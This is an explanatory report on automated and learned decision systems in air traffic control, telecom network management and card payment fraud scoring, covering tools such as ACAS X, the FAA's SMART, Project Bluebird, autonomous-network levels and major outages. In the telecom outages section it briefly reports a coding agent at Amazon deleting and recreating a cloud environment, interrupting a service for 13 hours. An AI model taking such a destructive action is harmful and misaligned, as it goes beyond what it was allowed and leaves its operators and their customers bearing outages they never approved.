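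Two aircraft at the same altitude, flying towards each other at 450 knots each on parallel paths 3 miles apart, close at 15 miles a minute. If they are 20 miles apart along the track, they will pass 3 miles from each other in 80 seconds. A conflict alert flashes on the controller's screen, and she decides which aircraft to turn. The alert also flashes if one pilot is about to turn anyway, because the calculation doesn't include the pilot's plans. Conflict probes predict further ahead by adding flight plans and wind forecasts. The one used by NATS, the company that controls most British airspace, predicts up to 18 minutes ahead.

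The last layer of protection against collisions is on board. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and can instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must follow these instructions even if a controller contradicts them. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, showed why this rule matters. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend, while the other followed the controller's instruction to descend even though its TCAS instructed it to climb. The controller's visual conflict alert was out of service for maintenance that night.

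The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is advisory on most aircraft, though some Airbus models can fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically. Near the ground, the system suppresses commands to climb or descend. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airliner's crew had received only a general traffic warning. A conflict alert had also sounded in the control tower.

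### How ACAS X gets its table

TCAS follows rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere wrote down how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer work out the best advice for every situation. A situation $s$ includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left before the aircraft meet, and any advice already given. The cost of giving advice $a$ is

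$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and works backwards second by second. The results go into a large table.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 20 for an alert. If the risk of collision is 2 per cent with no alert and 0.1 per cent with a "climb" alert, the expected penalty is 200 points for silence and 10 + 20 = 30 for "climb", so ACAS X advises the pilot to climb. Several seconds earlier, the risks might have been 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. The expected penalties would then have been 10 points for silence and 1 + 20 = 21 for "climb", so ACAS X would have waited. The optimisation thus reduces needless alerts without anyone choosing a single warning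 time.

In flight, the computer doesn't learn; it looks up the costs and averages them over the positions the aircraft might be in, since its sensors are imprecise. Reinforcement learning tackles the same kind of equation by trial and error, but ACAS X is classical optimisation because its designers supplied the probabilities.

Neural networks could be adopted in collision avoidance systems because they need less memory than lookup tables. For a version of ACAS X designed for drones, researchers trained networks to imitate a table of about 2 gigabytes, and the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Other researchers then tried to prove that these networks would always give sensible advice in certain situations. They proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. A certified table doesn't have this problem, because engineers can check its entries one by one.

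### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is part of a larger platform called Flow Management Data and Services, according to *MODERN SKIES* (FAA, 2026), the June announcement of the FAA's contract with the Boston company Air Space Intelligence. The platform is to become the core technology of the FAA's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. SMART uses the platform's data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart, in some cases weeks or months ahead. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis) reports that the software uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI.

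SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Managers there decide whether to act. If they accept a new route, controllers still have to separate the aircraft on it from other traffic.

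That makes SMART advisory, with more human review than most advisory tools get. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says, "The machine never makes a decision." Humans do have the authority to decide, but the local manager receives a recommendation that two other offices have already approved, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion) may make her less likely to question it. The FAA's headline figures don't include the share of recommendations that managers refuse, which would give some idea of how much checking they do.

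SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at Reagan National, Washington Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's extension to all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country. By then, according to agency figures that Pope reports, managers had used SMART to help reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

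These operator-reported figures amount to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days, from fewer than four rerouted flights a day at airports that together handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings daily. They are reasonable evidence that recommendations reach real flights, but little evidence about whether delays fell overall, because they cover only flights that changed route, and other flights may have waited longer as a result. It is also unclear what baseline the FAA used. A forecast of how long the original route would have taken would be less convincing than a comparison with similar days on which managers didn't use SMART.

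On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington launch until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. If the evaluation began at launch, it would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan and Pope both note that the announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training. Davis reports that officials said phased operational testing, training and assessments came before the expansion, but gives no results from them.

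The controllers' union, NATCA, said it couldn't judge the tool's effect on controllers because it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed for the same report, doubted that the tool would do much about the shortage of controllers, though he didn't fear an AI running out of control.

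The most likely result of a bad recommendation is a delay. In a worse case, SMART might underestimate the traffic heading for a gap between two storms and recommend that gap to flights from several regions. Each manager could find the change sensible for their own airspace, but the controller at the gap would then have too many aircraft to handle safely. The controller would have time to recover by slowing aircraft down or refusing more, but the planning error would have made it harder to keep them apart.

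The airlines might not catch such an error either. Air Space Intelligence sells a similar tool, Flyways, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers, whose dispatchers plan the same flights. If the two products share a weather model or a training method, an airline and the FAA could agree on a route because both had the same wrong forecast.

### Project Bluebird's AI controllers

Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is attempting the harder task of keeping aircraft apart. Its researchers are developing AI agents that issue the headings, altitudes and speeds a controller would give. (These agents are control programs and needn't contain a language model.)

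The AI agents work in a digital twin, a simulator of UK en route airspace built with records of real flights. The twin is probabilistic because the same instruction can have different results. An aircraft told to climb 10,000 feet takes four minutes at 2,500 feet a minute and nearly seven at 1,500. At 450 knots, it covers 20 more nautical miles while climbing at the slower rate. An instruction that is safe for a lightly loaded aircraft may put a heavy one in another's path, so an agent has to allow for both climb rates.

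The agents failed in their first real-time trial because their processing was too slow. A simulator can pause while a program calculates, but air traffic can't. Two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds, so a good instruction that arrives 20 seconds late may be useless. A test that scored only the quality of the decisions wouldn't reveal this kind of failure.

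Further trials followed, and the team planned to run the agents in shadow mode on live traffic in 2026, with human controllers in charge throughout. No public source seems to confirm that this trial had taken place by early December, so for now it counts only as announced.

Even a successful shadow trial would leave much of the agent's performance untested, because the aircraft wouldn't follow its instructions. If the agent would turn a flight left but the human controller turns it right, the real traffic no longer matches what the agent's plan would have produced, and nobody can observe how that plan would have ended. The researchers can continue the agent's version in the digital twin, but the result depends on the simulator again. Shadow mode is a much better test of a demand forecast, because the forecast doesn't change the demand it predicts.

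### Learned models in Europe and the regulators' levels

Europe's air traffic services already use machine learning for narrower jobs. The control centre in Maastricht, which handles upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, uses learned models to predict the routes flights will actually take. These often differ from the flight plans because controllers give pilots shortcuts. Better route predictions improve the forecast of how busy each sector will be, which managers use to decide whether to split a sector between more controllers. If nobody reviews each predicted route, the model's output enters the forecast automatically, but a person still decides how to respond to the forecast.

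Some tools for spacing arrivals also use machine-learning estimates, such as how long an aircraft will occupy the runway after landing. The tools mark a recommended gap on the controller's screen. Most of the evidence for these uses comes from the operators and suppliers themselves.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides decisions and actions between people and software:

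| EASA level | What the AI does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | The person |
| 1B | Supports a decision | The person |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the person directs | The person, who can take over |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Shared, but the person can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards | The person steps in when alerted |
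| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The software |

On this scale, SMART would be level 1B. Project Bluebird's agents would reach at least 2B if they controlled real aircraft with a controller watching. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so developers of level 3 systems have no equivalent guidance. The FAA's AI safety roadmap, also from 2024, instead distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. This distinction matters for approval because test results may no longer apply to a model that has changed since the test.

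### What stopped departures in November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radio communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA halted nearly all departures, and traffic didn't resume until 8:15. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, though the FAA didn't attribute all of them to the stop.

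SMART had gone nationwide three days earlier, and speculation that it was involved began at once. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that evening that Air Space Intelligence denied any connection, but a vendor would be expected to do so. The later accounts are stronger evidence. The FAA, its network contractor and the maker of the new equipment disagree about who was at fault, and each would benefit if the cause lay elsewhere, yet all of their explanations concern telecommunications equipment and none involves SMART.

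FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave the most detailed sequence of events to a House subcommittee on 1 December (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. When the contractor returned on 13 November, an undetected fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the technician from configuring the router properly, but he forced the change through. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network.

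Connection attempts reached 200 to 250 a second, more than the older equipment could handle. The second site involved was a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked both sites.

The parties still dispute the root cause. In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had worked with its suppliers and the FAA to identify the cause, and it asked the manufacturer for a software modification. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says its device worked as configured and wasn't a router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the equipment wasn't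 defective and that the contractor had configured it wrongly. He also said that L3Harris hadn't yet handed over its logs from the outage, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

More than one of these explanations may be right. Sixty-eight earlier installations had caused no such trouble, so the failure probably required an unusual combination, such as a bad line and a forced configuration on a network with two kinds of router. A configuration error also has a precedent in a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights, described in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The department's inspector general traced that outage to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the two companies that later formed L3Harris.

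The failure spread through ordinary software automation, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that a learned model was involved. A person started the failure, and network equipment spread it by automatically sending and forwarding messages. Duffy described "looping of data". In a loop, a message can return to a device that has already forwarded it and be sent again. If every message produced two more, ten rounds would turn one message into 1,024 before anyone could approve or stop them.

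People decided to halt departures, which worked partly like a fail-safe design. Aircraft on the ground were safe, but those already flying still needed controllers, radios and radar until they landed. The FAA could clear the sky gradually because some frequencies and radar feeds had survived. A complete loss of communications would have been far more dangerous, since an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as a train can.

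### A cut cable in September

The outage of 21 September, the day SMART launched, began with a blown circuit at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia, which also handles traffic for Newark. Staff tried to switch to the backup line and found that a construction crew in New Jersey had cut it. Duffy said the crew worked for Amtrak, but Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, which appears to describe the same cut, names NJ Transit. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at New York's Kennedy and LaGuardia airports.

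The two outages call for different protections. In September, a facility lost its connection, and the disruption stayed in the region that depended on that facility. Another intact cable on a separate route would probably have prevented it. In November, enough of the network was working to carry a flood of messages to centres across the country, and by Bedford's account a backup line was part of the problem. Another cable might only have given the messages another path. Limits on how many messages a device may send and a way to isolate a faulty site quickly would have been more useful.

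A backup computer that runs the same software as the primary can fail on the same input. In August 2023, NATS's flight-planning software in Britain received a valid flight plan that contained two waypoints with the same name. It couldn't resolve the route and shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system took over, processed the same flight plan with the same software, and shut down too. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. A second copy of a learned model would also be little help with an input that the first copy had mishandled.

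## Telecom network management

Software in a mobile network adjusts handovers, moves traffic between cells and switches cells off at night without a person approving each change. Much of it follows rules written by engineers, though learned models now make some of the decisions. Operators rate their automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Each rating applies to a particular task, but it is easy to mistake for a rating of the whole network. The largest telecom outages have come from ordinary configuration changes, similar to the router installation that preceded the US ground stop of November 2026.

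### Self-organising networks

A cell is the area that one radio on a mast serves. Since about 2008, the standards body for mobile networks, 3GPP, has specified self-organising functions, which tune cells' settings without an engineer. One of them manages handovers. A phone moves from cell A to its neighbour B when

$$M_B + O_{AB} > M_A + H$$

has held for a set time, usually a fraction of a second. $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the signal strengths the phone measures, on a decibel scale. The margin $H$ keeps the phone from bouncing between two equally strong cells, and $O_{AB}$ is an offset that the network can set for each pair of cells.

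With a margin of 3 dB and no offset, the phone moves from cell A to cell B once B's signal is more than 3 dB stronger. If many calls drop because phones leave A too late, the handover function can raise the offset to 1 dB, so that phones leave at 2 dB. This adjustment doesn't require ML. Load balancing uses the same offset. If A is full and B is half empty, an offset of 4 dB moves phones at the edge of A even when B's signal is slightly weaker. The weaker signal can then cause dropped calls, which lead the handover function to change the offset back. Engineers prevent this conflict by limiting the offset's range or giving one function priority.

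The RAN intelligent controller (RIC) is a newer place to put such functions. RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and their equipment. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that wants equipment from different suppliers to work together, divides control into three loops by speed:

| Loop | Time scale | Where it runs | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Under 10 milliseconds | Base station | Which phone transmits next |
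| Near-real-time | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Near-real-time RIC | Which cell should serve a phone |
| Non-real-time | Over 1 second, often minutes or hours | Non-real-time RIC | Which cells sleep tonight |

Operators can install programs from other companies on both controllers, and a program may contain a learned model or a few simple rules. The slower controller sends policies to the faster one. The base station keeps its own scheduler and keeps operating if it loses contact with the RIC.

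T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a US winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how much ML was involved, since self-organising functions could already tilt antennas by following rules.

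### One cell through the night

A village mast has two cells. The coverage cell uses a low frequency that reaches every house. The capacity cell uses a higher frequency and can carry eight times as much traffic. Before the capacity cell goes to sleep, software estimates how busy the coverage cell would be without it:

$$u_{\text{after}} = u_{\text{cov}} + 8\,u_{\text{cap}}.$$

At half past midnight the coverage cell is 15 per cent busy and the capacity cell 3 per cent, so the estimate is 15 + 24 = 39 per cent. Engineers have set the software to act once the estimate has stayed below 50 per cent for 15 minutes. It then stops admitting phones to the capacity cell, hands the remaining ones to the coverage cell, saves the settings and turns off the transmitter. If this saves 500 watts for five hours, the mast uses 2.5 kilowatt-hours less that night.

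The cell wakes if the coverage cell is more than 70 per cent busy, if too many calls drop, or at 5.30 a.m. at the latest. The gap between 50 and 70 per cent stops the cell from switching on and off every few minutes. A further limit prevents the software from ever turning off the coverage cell.

Rollback here means restoring the sleeping cell's saved settings and turning its transmitter back on. If this takes two minutes and a late train brings in 300 passengers, their data is slow for those two minutes, but most of them can still make calls. If the cell doesn't come back on, the software can only raise an alarm and keep the neighbouring cells awake until a technician arrives.

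All of this is rules and arithmetic. ML can add a forecast of the night's traffic as an automatic input to the existing rules, so that the cell goes to sleep earlier and wakes before the first commuters arrive. A model could also choose each cell's sleep threshold within a fixed range, for example 40 to 60 per cent, which would be a bounded closed loop. In either design the 70 per cent trigger uses measured traffic, so a bad forecast usually just wastes some energy or slows service for a few minutes. The exception is an event that affects every mast at once, such as an earthquake at 3 a.m., which would fill the coverage cells across a region while the capacity cells were still waking up.

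The Danish operator TDC Net, working with Ericsson, was the first to have energy saving on its radio network validated at Level 4 of the scheme run by TM Forum, an industry association. TM Forum (2025) said this demonstrated "a path to" lower operating costs, which is a weaker claim than a measured saving.

### What the levels measure

3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* divides network management into five tasks and assigns each one to people, to the system, or to both:

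| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Awareness means knowing the network's condition, and intent means the goal. At Level 4, an engineer might ask for the lowest energy use that still gives 95 per cent of users a usable connection, and the system would work out which cells to put in sleep mode. At every level, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides the system's.

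The levels don't correspond neatly to closed-loop control. A cell that enters sleep mode at fixed thresholds acts without approval but may count only as Level 2, because engineers made the decision when they wrote the rule. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes Level 2 as closed-loop operation of specific units through "statically configured rules". Its description of Level 4 includes AI modelling and continuous learning, whereas the 3GPP framework requires only that the system perform the tasks.

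TM Forum assesses one scenario at a time, meaning one process in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. In its taxonomy, Level 4 applies to "select scenarios" and only Level 5 applies to all of them, a distinction that Telecoms Tech News (2026) points to and that press releases tend to leave out. A program that can restart a faulty radio may have neither the data nor the commands to repair a routing fault in the core, which connects the masts to each other and to the internet. Joining these programs up is hard. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60 per cent of respondents rated integration across domains as very challenging.

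A Level 4 scenario does not necessarily involve controlling the live network. Telefónica's Brazilian company, Vivo, reached Level 4 in planning its transmission network, and reports benefits including a 60 per cent reduction in budget approval time.

### Forty validations and 21 per cent

Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators by June 2026. In TM Forum's latest survey, only 21 per cent of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. These results are compatible because a validation covers one scenario, while survey respondents rated everything their company runs.

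Suppose an operator has six parts of its network and seven processes in each, or 42 scenarios. Two are at Level 4 and the others average 2.3. Its overall level is

$$\frac{2 \times 4 + 40 \times 2.3}{42} \approx 2.4,$$

so it can hold two Level 4 certificates and still correctly answer "Level 2". Telefónica is a real case. It finished 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases, but its target for 2028 is an average of 3.75, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). It hopes to reach Level 4 in three of its four main markets by 2030, TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026) reports.

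The rise from 19 to 21 per cent is too small to mean much. The survey had 125 respondents from 80 companies, so 21 per cent is about 26 people, and even a random sample of 125 would have a standard error of more than three percentage points. *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress* (Webb, 2025) reports an intermediate survey, conducted from February to April 2025, in which 17 per cent chose Level 3 and 4 per cent chose Level 4. The total was already 21 per cent, which makes the trend look even flatter. China wasn't represented in that survey, though many of the validated networks are Chinese.

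TM Forum (2025) reported 48 validation certificates in November 2025, more than the 40 it reported in June 2026, probably because the earlier total included Levels 2 and 3. It also said that 35 of the 48 had gone to "21 leading operator networks", but these belong to 12 companies, because TM Forum counted four provincial branches of China Mobile and seven of China Telecom separately. The June total is also out of date, since TM Forum awarded more than 35 further validations in November 2026, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026), though some of these may be for lower levels.

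Other surveys give very different results. Fierce Network cites an Accenture study that put 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1, compared with 48 per cent in Webb's survey. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* (2025) found that 6 per cent operated highly autonomous networks. Bain & Company, working with TM Forum, found 20 per cent at Level 4 or 5, but only "in select domains". NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* put 88 per cent of organisations between Levels 1 and 3, a range broad enough to be consistent with most other estimates, and only about a quarter of its respondents were operators. The surveys' sponsors have an interest in the results, and respondents have to grade themselves on a scale that leaves much to judgement. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum itself found its self-assessment tool too subjective and is working on improvements.

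### NBN Co's weather problem

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. The validation covers service assurance (maintaining service quality) for one service on the fixed wireless network, which connects rural homes by radio. Ericsson (2026), the supplier, names handling atmospheric ducting as a key application. Ducting occurs in certain weather, when layers of air bend radio signals so that they travel much further than usual and a distant mast interferes with a local one.

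Ericsson describes an AI agent that turns a service goal into tasks, predicts when quality will fall, finds the cause, and chooses and carries out a correction. If the correction doesn't work, the software can reverse it. All this happens "without human intervention in the standard operational flow". TM Forum gave the system the top mark in all eight capability areas, for a score of 4.0.

This is reasonable evidence that a bounded closed loop is in service, because someone other than the supplier assessed it, though TM Forum is an association of operators and suppliers and promotes the scheme. The evidence of benefit is much weaker. Ericsson claims fewer and shorter weather problems but gives no figures. The 800,000 homes and businesses it cites are those the network covers, not the customers who noticed an improvement. It is also unclear which settings the agent can change, how often events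 fall outside the standard flow, and whether the agent contains a language model.

Ducting suits this kind of control because engineers can measure the interference, the weather usually lasts long enough to try a correction, and a poor choice affects only one group of masts. Assuming that the same software could safely manage the routers at the centre of the network would be risky.

In Malaysia, Ericsson and Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a national 5G network, have Level 4 validation for three of five categories of radio fault: equipment, communications and environmental. These three account for 98 per cent of daily incidents, according to a DNB figure reported in Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). If TM Forum uses the usual alarm categories, the other two are service quality and processing errors (which include software failures).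 Some of the worst outages begin with faults in these two categories, though they may make up only 2 per cent of incidents.

The Saudi operator stc and IBM also have a closed-loop system for repairing faults. TM Forum (2026), which gave the project an award, reports that the system processes about 2.1 million alarms a day and locates 99.2 per cent of faults correctly. The remaining 0.8 per cent could lead to repairs in the wrong place. Manual interventions fell by half.

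Systems that carry out their own decisions are still rare. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, with carrying out those actions as a longer-term ambition. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, all of which still had a human reviewer involved in handling exceptions.

### China Mobile's savings

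China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by subscribers, makes the biggest claims. In June 2025 TM Forum credited its programme with an 80 per cent drop in major network faults. It also put the savings at upwards of 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and the work of more than 3,200 people for a year. Later reports also cite a 30 per cent cut in back-office maintenance staff and 30 per cent faster repairs.

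The electricity figure is physically plausible. China Mobile has more than two million 5G base stations, typically with three cells each. If six million cells each saved 2.5 kilowatt-hours a night, as the village cell did, the total would be about 5.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. But this calculation assumes rule-based control alone, so a saving of that size wouldn't show that ML contributed much. TM Forum's announcement also gives no period or baseline for the figure, and newer radios use less power whatever software controls them.

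The fault figure is harder to check, partly because the announcement doesn't define a major fault. Major faults should be rare, so an 80 per cent drop could be a fall from five to one in some part of the network, and chance may explain part of it.

It is also unclear how much of China Mobile had reached Level 4. According to the same announcement, the company was "nearing" Level 4 in several areas. Bain & Company reported in 2025 that China Mobile had completed trials and planned to deploy nationwide over three years. By March 2026, TM Forum attributed the staff savings to "reaching Level 4" in China Mobile's operations centres. The November 2025 certificates went to four of the company's 31 provincial branches, those in Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Henan.

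CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, comes closest to providing an outside check. According to TM Forum, it agreed to supply experts for the forum's validations in China and to test performance on live networks. As a government institute, it isn't entirely independent of state-owned China Mobile, but live tests are better than a questionnaire. The claimed savings are reported by operators, and no public audit of them seems to exist. A certificate for the level of autonomy doesn't confirm them.

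### Outages from ordinary changes

TM Forum states that the "overwhelming majority" of network outages come from human error during changes, and argues that automation could eliminate many of these errors. It gives no data for this. The best-known outages fit the claim about human error, but they fit the claim about automation less well, because automatic systems helped several of the errors spread.

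On 4 October 2021 a Facebook engineer issued a command to check spare capacity on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. A bug stopped a safety program from blocking the command, which disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and automatically withdrew themselves from the internet. Withdrawing makes sense when one location has a fault, since traffic can go to another. But every location withdrew at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours.

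The network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, failed for about a day in July 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers were overloaded, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Many couldn't call emergency services, and Interac debit payments stopped across the country. A review for Canada's telecom regulator found that Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the early phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating to low for the sixth phase, during which the network failed. The algorithm was only advisory, and nothing in the public account suggests that it was a learned model.

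In November 2023, about ten million Australians lost Optus service after a routing change arrived from another network. Around 90 Optus routers received more routes than their preset limits allowed and disconnected to protect themselves. As with the generators in Spain, each device followed a sensible local rule, but the combined disconnections shut down the system.

No large telecom outage seems to have been publicly attributed to a decision by an ML model or an AI agent. Two cases from neighbouring industries come close. In November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, duplicated entries in a file of inputs for a bot-detection model. The oversized file crashed the software that loaded it on Cloudflare's servers, and sites around the world went down. The model's decisions did not cause the outage. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that an Amazon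 coding agent had deleted and recreated a cloud environment, interrupting one service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the interruption to the access rights that staff had given the agent.

The lack of telecom cases is only weak evidence that learned control is safe, because few models have permission to change the core network and operators seldom publish full investigations. A badly tuned model in the radio network would probably slow data in some districts, which might never count as an outage.

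### How far rollback and staged rollout help

Rollback works well for a single cell because the control link still works when the radio is off. In their outages, Facebook and Rogers lost their control links as well. Rogers managed its equipment over the same network that carried customers' traffic, so the failure also cut off the people who had to repair it. Facebook's separate management network was down too, so the company had to send engineers to its data centres. A separate network would have helped Rogers more than a better rollback program, but only if it kept working when the main one failed.

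Reversing a faulty network change may not restore service right away. In February 2024, AT&T added misconfigured equipment to its network, which disconnected every phone as a safeguard. Staff reversed the change within about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours, according to the Federal Communications Commission, because millions of phones re-registering at once overwhelmed the systems that admit them to the network.

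In a staged rollout, the operator makes a change in a few places and waits before continuing. If a fault appears in each changed cell with probability $p$ per hour, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ cells over $t$ hours is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{nt}.$$

Suppose an operator puts a new model into 100 of its 10,000 cells, and each of those cells has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each hour. The operator has less than a 10 per cent chance of noticing a failure in the first hour but about a 91 per cent chance after a day, so the length of the trial matters as much as the number of cells. The calculation assumes that cells fail independently, so it doesn't cover a fault that appears only when neighbouring cells all run the new model and pass phones back and forth, or one that only a crowded stadium would trigger.

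Success in the early stages of a rollout also gives false confidence when later stages are different, as the lowered risk rating at Rogers showed. Staging does little to prevent routing failures, because a router passes route changes to its neighbours within seconds, and changing one router can disturb all the others. Limits on how many routes each router accepts, and a tested response for when a router reaches its limit, matter more there.

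These protections work the same whether a person, a script or a model makes the change, but they must also cover updates to the model. Cloudflare sent its file to the whole network within minutes, without the staged rollout that companies commonly use for new software. So far the best-documented Level 4 scenarios are in radio networks, where a mistake usually affects only the area near the mast. According to Computer Weekly, Telefónica is also deploying autonomous fault detection and repair in Vivo's 5G core. A wrong repair there could affect far more customers before anyone reversed it.

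## Payment authorisation, fraud scoring and routing

Card payment authorisation is probably where most people most often encounter closed-loop decisions by a learned model. When a bank's software refuses a card, usually no employee has seen the payment, and a machine learning score may have determined the outcome. The money moves between banks later, through systems that run on fixed rules.

### From the shop to the bank and back

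When a customer buys headphones from an online shop, the shop sends the card details to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes an authorisation request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer's software checks that the card is valid, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the payment doesn't look fraudulent. It then sends a code for approval or refusal back by the same route, usually within a second or two of the request.

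Software can calculate a fraud score at three points on this route, each time from different information:

| Where | What the software sees best | What it can do without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's processor | The device, the order, the delivery address | Block the payment before it reaches the network, or ask for an extra check |
| Card network | The same card at many merchants | Send a score to the issuer, or decide if the issuer is unavailable |
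| Issuer | The cardholder's balance and history | Approve, refuse or ask for an extra check |

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant International, a large company that processes card payments for merchants, scores each payment. Every card payment triggers a scoring request, and the whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review the payment. Fetching the past transactions of the user, card and device takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then takes 47 milliseconds on average, and finishes within about 80 milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests. Finally, a separate program combines the score with written rules and returns the decision.

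An analyst can still review an order when the shop can wait before sending the goods. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) describes a gift card exchange that once manually reviewed up to 18 per cent of its orders. With custom models from the vendor Sardine, that share fell to 0.25 per cent. The rate of chargebacks, which are payments the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them, fell from 0.53 to 0.29 per cent, though this drop comes from a before-and-after comparison at one company.

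### When a refusal pays

Whether to refuse a payment depends on the chance of fraud and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, $L$ the loss if a fraud goes through, and $m$ the cost of refusing a good customer. Approving the payment costs $pL$ on average, and refusing it costs $(1-p)m$. Refusal is cheaper when

$$pL > (1-p)\,m, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

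With $m$ = $5 and $L$ = $100, the threshold is 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8 per cent. A payment with a 3 per cent chance of fraud costs $3 on average to approve and $4.85 to refuse, so the software should approve it. At the threshold, the software would refuse 20 good customers for each thief, and the $100 lost on those customers would equal the $100 saved by stopping the thief.

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model can rank payments perfectly by risk and still give probabilities that are all twice the real value. The software would then start refusing customers at a real risk of 2.4 per cent. Banks therefore have to check scores against which payments turned out to be fraudulent, which is slow because cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraud.

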